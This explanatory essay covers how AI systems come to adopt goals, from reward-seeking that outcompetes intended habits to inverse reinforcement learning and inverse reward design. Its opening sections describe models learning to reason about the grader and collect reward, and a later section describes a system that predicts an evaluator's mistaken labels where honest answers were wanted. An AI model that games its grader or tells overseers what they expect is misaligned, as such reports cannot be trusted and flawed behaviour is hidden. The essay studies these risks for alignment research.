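Initial frequency matters more in this equation than under Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, each example adds the same average amount to the log-odds of a hypothesis, however improbable the hypothesis is. In this equation, a rare behaviour grows slowly because it seldom occurs and so is seldom rewarded. With the same advantage, a behaviour that starts at 0.01% takes more than 90 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, compared with about twice as long under Bayes' rule.

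*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a system can earn reward in each environment either by reasoning about the grader or by using habits specific to the task. Practice improves both methods, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. If reasoning about the grader works better at first and its improvement carries over at least as well, each new environment strengthens it. With enough environments, it becomes the dominant method even if the system used it very rarely at first.

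This is a fitness effect, since the model's equations contain no penalty for complexity. Simplicity could have the same effect, though. If each task-specific habit takes 20 bits and reward-seeking takes 1,000, reward-seeking is the shorter solution once there are more than 50 environments. A commenter on the post suggests adding a penalty for skills to the model, which would bring it closer to a simplicity argument.

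Researchers could separate the two effects by continuing training after both methods earn full reward. Neither method would then have a fitness advantage, but a preference for simplicity could still shift the system towards reward-seeking. The o3 results can't distinguish the two effects. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because it scores well in many environments, which is a fitness explanation, but they measured behaviour, not complexity.

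Fitness probably matters more than simplicity in determining whether a model adopts reward-seeking or the intended goal. Both goals apply in every environment and can have short pointers, so simplicity does little to favor either one. If the grader is flawed, fitness favors reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker earns more whenever the grader rewards something the designers did not want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several simple motivations that earn the most reward possible, and suggests that inoculation prompting can bring the intended motivation close to earning as much. If the training instructions ask for whatever the grader rewards, a model that follows them loses little reward.

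## Can a simplicity prior recover a person's goals from behaviour?

In the cases so far, a system picked up its goal as a by-product of training. In value learning, a system explicitly infers what people want from what they do, and then pursues it. Several goals can again fit the data equally well. Choosing the simplest one fails here for an additional reason, because people make mistakes and their behaviour alone doesn't show which of their actions are mistakes.

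### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that observed behaviour would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They identified degeneracy as a key difficulty, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, since it makes every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. They also added a penalty that favours simpler rewards, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

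Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which kinds are. One harmless change is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), with zero for final states, and adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole episode the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same whatever route the mouse takes. Shaping can therefore pay a mouse for each step towards the cheese and charge it for each step away without changing its best route.

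Other changes to the reward function leave behaviour the same only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to a lit room or a dark room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as a reward of 3 for the lit room and −1 for the dark room, so both reward functions produce the same behaviour. If the action later leads only to the dark room, it is worth 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's effects differ between two environments, a reward function that fits behaviour perfectly in the first can give that action any value in the second. The result assumes that rewards may depend on where an action leads.

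More observations of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity, because behaviour identifies the reward only up to shaping, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a person's beliefs are ambiguous too, because an odd action may come from an unusual desire or a mistaken belief about the action's effects.

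### A posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the single best reward with a probability distribution. They assume that a person in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = e^(α·Q(s, a, R)) / Σ_b e^(α·Q(s, b, R))

Here Q(s, a, R) is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally for reward R, and α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed actions gives the likelihood, and Bayes' rule then gives

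P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) · P(R)

Suppose a person steers the mouse along a corridor, with cheese three steps to the right and the corner three steps to the left. With γ = 0.9, a person who wants the cheese values a step right at 0.9² = 0.81 and a step left, which delays the cheese by two steps, at 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If α is 10, this person goes right 82% of the time, while a person who wants the corner goes right 18% of the time. Each step right from a position midway between the two therefore multiplies the odds that the person wants the cheese by about 4.7. An observer who started with odds of four to one that the person wants the corner would, after three such choices, have odds of about 25 to 1 that the person wants the cheese.

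Simplicity can enter through the prior P(R). A Laplacian prior, for example, falls off exponentially with the size of the reward in each state, so it favours rewards close to zero almost everywhere. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the person acts optimally and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward under this prior, which makes that algorithm a form of Occam's razor. In simulated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's, but it used a uniform prior, so the improvement did not come from a preference for simplicity.

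The corridor calculation depends on the sign of α. If α is −10, the person reliably chooses the worse action, and the odds after the same three steps to the right are about 400 to 1 that the person wants the corner. We cannot infer the sign from the moves, because "wants the cheese, α = 10" and "wants the corner, α = −10" give each move the same probability.

### Three degenerate explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extends this problem from one number to everything that connects a person's wants with their actions, called the planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy, so it includes all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows π completely, so watching the person for longer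 adds nothing.

Any reward can then explain any behaviour, since one possible planner returns π whatever the reward. Suppose the person goes to the cheese unless it is on the bottom row, where they never notice it and walk to the corner instead. The table compares the explanation most people would give with three degenerate ones, and shows how a system that accepted each explanation would try to help.

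| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person acts | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The cheese | Takes short routes but overlooks the bottom row | Point out the cheese on the bottom row |
| No preferences | Nothing | Makes these moves regardless | Anything |
| Perfectly rational | To make exactly these moves | Always picks the best move | Let the person walk past the cheese |
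| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid exactly these moves | Always picks the worst move | Prevent every one of these moves |

All four predict the behaviour perfectly, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. The obvious remedy is a prior that favours short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure length by Kolmogorov complexity K and show in two steps why the degenerate explanations are nearly as short as any:

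1. Applying the planner to the reward turns any explanation into the behaviour, and the instruction to do this is short. The behaviour therefore needs at most a few more bits than the simplest explanation.
2. Each degenerate explanation is a short addition to a description of the behaviour. For the rational one, the reward is "1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0" and the planner is "pick the action with the highest immediate reward".

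It follows that

K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(simplest explanation) + c

where c is the cost of these short instructions. An artificial programming language could make this constant enormous, so the theorem is restricted to languages that express such operations briefly.

A second result is that the opposite reward can explain the same behaviour. Given a reasonable pair (p, R), one can negate the reward and use a planner that negates it back. The new pair's description is only two minus signs longer. A system that settled on the negated reward would work against everything the person wants.

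### How much the theorem proves

A degenerate explanation that is nearly as simple as the simplest explanation can still be much less or much more probable under the prior than the reasonable one. Suppose that the prior halves with each extra bit, and that building a degenerate explanation from the behaviour takes 40 bits. If the reasonable explanation is the shortest way to generate the behaviour, the prior could favour it by up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, to one. If the reasonable explanation needs 1,000 bits more than the behaviour does, the prior favours the degenerate one by at least 2⁹⁶⁰ to one.

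The outcome therefore depends on whether the reasonable explanation is longer than necessary to generate the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with informal arguments. A reasonable explanation has to specify exactly how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements. Thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

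These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complex, but so is the behaviour it explains. If goals and a flawed planner generate people's behaviour, the shortest program for it might contain both. A similar construction in physics would replace the laws of nature with an initial condition that lists everything that will ever happen, but few people would conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

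Still, the analogy fails when the purpose is to help someone. An observer who only wants to predict what a person will do can use any of the explanations. But a helper pursues only the reward and tries to improve on the planner, so its actions depend on how the explanation separates the two. It is also doubtful that a brain contains one reward function and one planner that a search for the shortest program could find.

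A toy example from Armstrong shows that knowing a system's mechanism may reveal little about its goals. A machine presses one button until somebody presses a switch, and then it presses another. It may have wanted to press the first button all along, with the switch overriding that goal. It may have wanted to press the second all along, with the switch allowing it to do so. Or the switch may change what it wants. The whole algorithm is known and very short, yet it is consistent with all three interpretations.

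### What extra assumptions cost

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People cannot get these beliefs from observation alone.

The most common assumption is that people are nearly rational and make random errors, as in the formula with α. But overlooking a row is a systematic error. Suppose the person in the corridor wants the cheese, but fails to notice it and heads for the corner at ten such junctions. An observer who treats these choices as independent evidence will multiply the odds that the person wants the corner by about five million, and more data will make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. *Inverse Reinforcement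 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalising condition to pick one reward from those that fit the behaviour. This always gives a definite answer, but if the model of behaviour is wrong, it may not be the person's actual reward.

Researchers can also model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, or start with a nearly rational model of the planner and adjust it to fit the data. Another option is to trust what people report. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers treating stated regret as accurate, which would identify some actions as mistakes. But people sometimes lie or mislead.

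In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter suggested requiring a simple reward and a planner that is good at achieving it, but noticed that this tends to pick out things people seek as a means to other ends. Another reply was that such assumptions can go badly wrong. If human actions were making a disastrous future more likely than random actions would, a system that assumed people are good at getting what they want would infer that they want the disaster. Armstrong objected that each degenerate reward is easy to exclude, but there are so many that excluding them all amounts to specifying the right answer by hand. Nobody in the exchange showed how many assumptions would be enough, so his objection remains an informed guess.

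The same difficulty arises when a person gives feedback on an AI's behaviour but sees only part of what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what the person believes happened. Even with an exact model of those beliefs and complete feedback, some ambiguity can remain, because some differences in value may never affect the feedback.

### When the evaluator cannot tell the difference

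Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system. Their proof rests on a more general result. If two goals do equally well in training, a method that may output any capable agent may output one that pursues the wrong goal outside training. For example, a system trained on an engineer's labels to judge code could learn to predict those labels instead of reporting its own best guess. The two would differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

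If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will predict the label instead of answering honestly, because doing so earns more reward.

The proof that honesty cannot be guaranteed covers only training methods that are indifferent between capable agents. A learner with a simplicity prior is not indifferent, so it could in principle always produce the honest system or always produce the dishonest one. The theorem does not establish how likely either outcome is, and its proof assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption, an honest system would also have to translate what it knows into human terms, which could make honesty more complex than dishonesty.

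### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Instead of choosing one goal, a system can keep several and act with all of them in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this to rewards that designers write down. They treat the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants, and assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. With a true reward that adds up weights w on features such as types of terrain, the posterior is

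P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · e^(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ is the average amount of each feature that a robot following the proxy encounters in the training environment, and β measures the designer's skill. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt but not lava. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero for every proxy. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and its posterior equals its prior. A robot that took the proxy literally would plan as if crossing lava carried no penalty.

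Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 0.1, a shortcut saves three steps but crosses one square of lava, and the weight on lava is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward gains 0.3 by taking the shortcut. Ramachandran and Amir proved more generally that the policy with the highest expected reward is the one that is optimal for the mean reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward among samples from the posterior. In the example, that is a lava weight of −1, which makes the shortcut 0.7 worse than the longer route, so the robot goes around.

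In grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map, a robot using this method reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. The method also helped when the robot received only 50 raw measurements per square and nobody had defined lava as a category. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained on the familiar terrains, because it then had to find rewards that matched behaviour planned on already classified terrain and also work out how uncertain those rewards were.

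The robot's caution is indiscriminate, so it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Information from more environments can narrow the posterior. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate proxy reward for each environment, and the method multiplies the likelihoods. Even one environment with lava would then provide evidence about lava's weight in the reward.

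### Two hypotheses about the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used several reward hypotheses on CoinRun, a game in which earlier agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and recorded images of what it saw. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two reward functions, one that matched reaching the end of the level and one that matched reaching the coin.

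ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it found the two hypotheses. It is a diversification method, meaning that it trains several models to fit the same labelled data while pushing them to differ. Some of these methods penalise models for relying on the same features, and others for making related predictions on unlabelled data. Pushing the models apart deliberately counteracts a preference for the simplest solution, which would keep producing the same one.

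| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of the two rewards | 65.4% |
| Maximises the reward a person chose | 71.7% |

For the last row, a person would look at two images, each showing success under one hypothesis, and pick the right one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on its own version of that reward. It did clearly better than with standard training, but still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. It had also seen unlabelled examples of the new situation in advance, which a system that first encounters the situation in use would not have.

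Averaging the two rewards helped here because an agent can often both collect the coin and reach the end. It would not have protected the robot from lava, because the danger did not show in the average.

The person's choice supplied one bit, which is enough to decide between two hypotheses. With a longer list, each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining goals, so about 20 answers could pick one goal out of a million, as long as the right goal is on the list and the person can recognise it. But choosing an image is also behaviour, so the system can learn from it only by assuming that people pick the outcome they want. No amount of watching people could establish that assumption.
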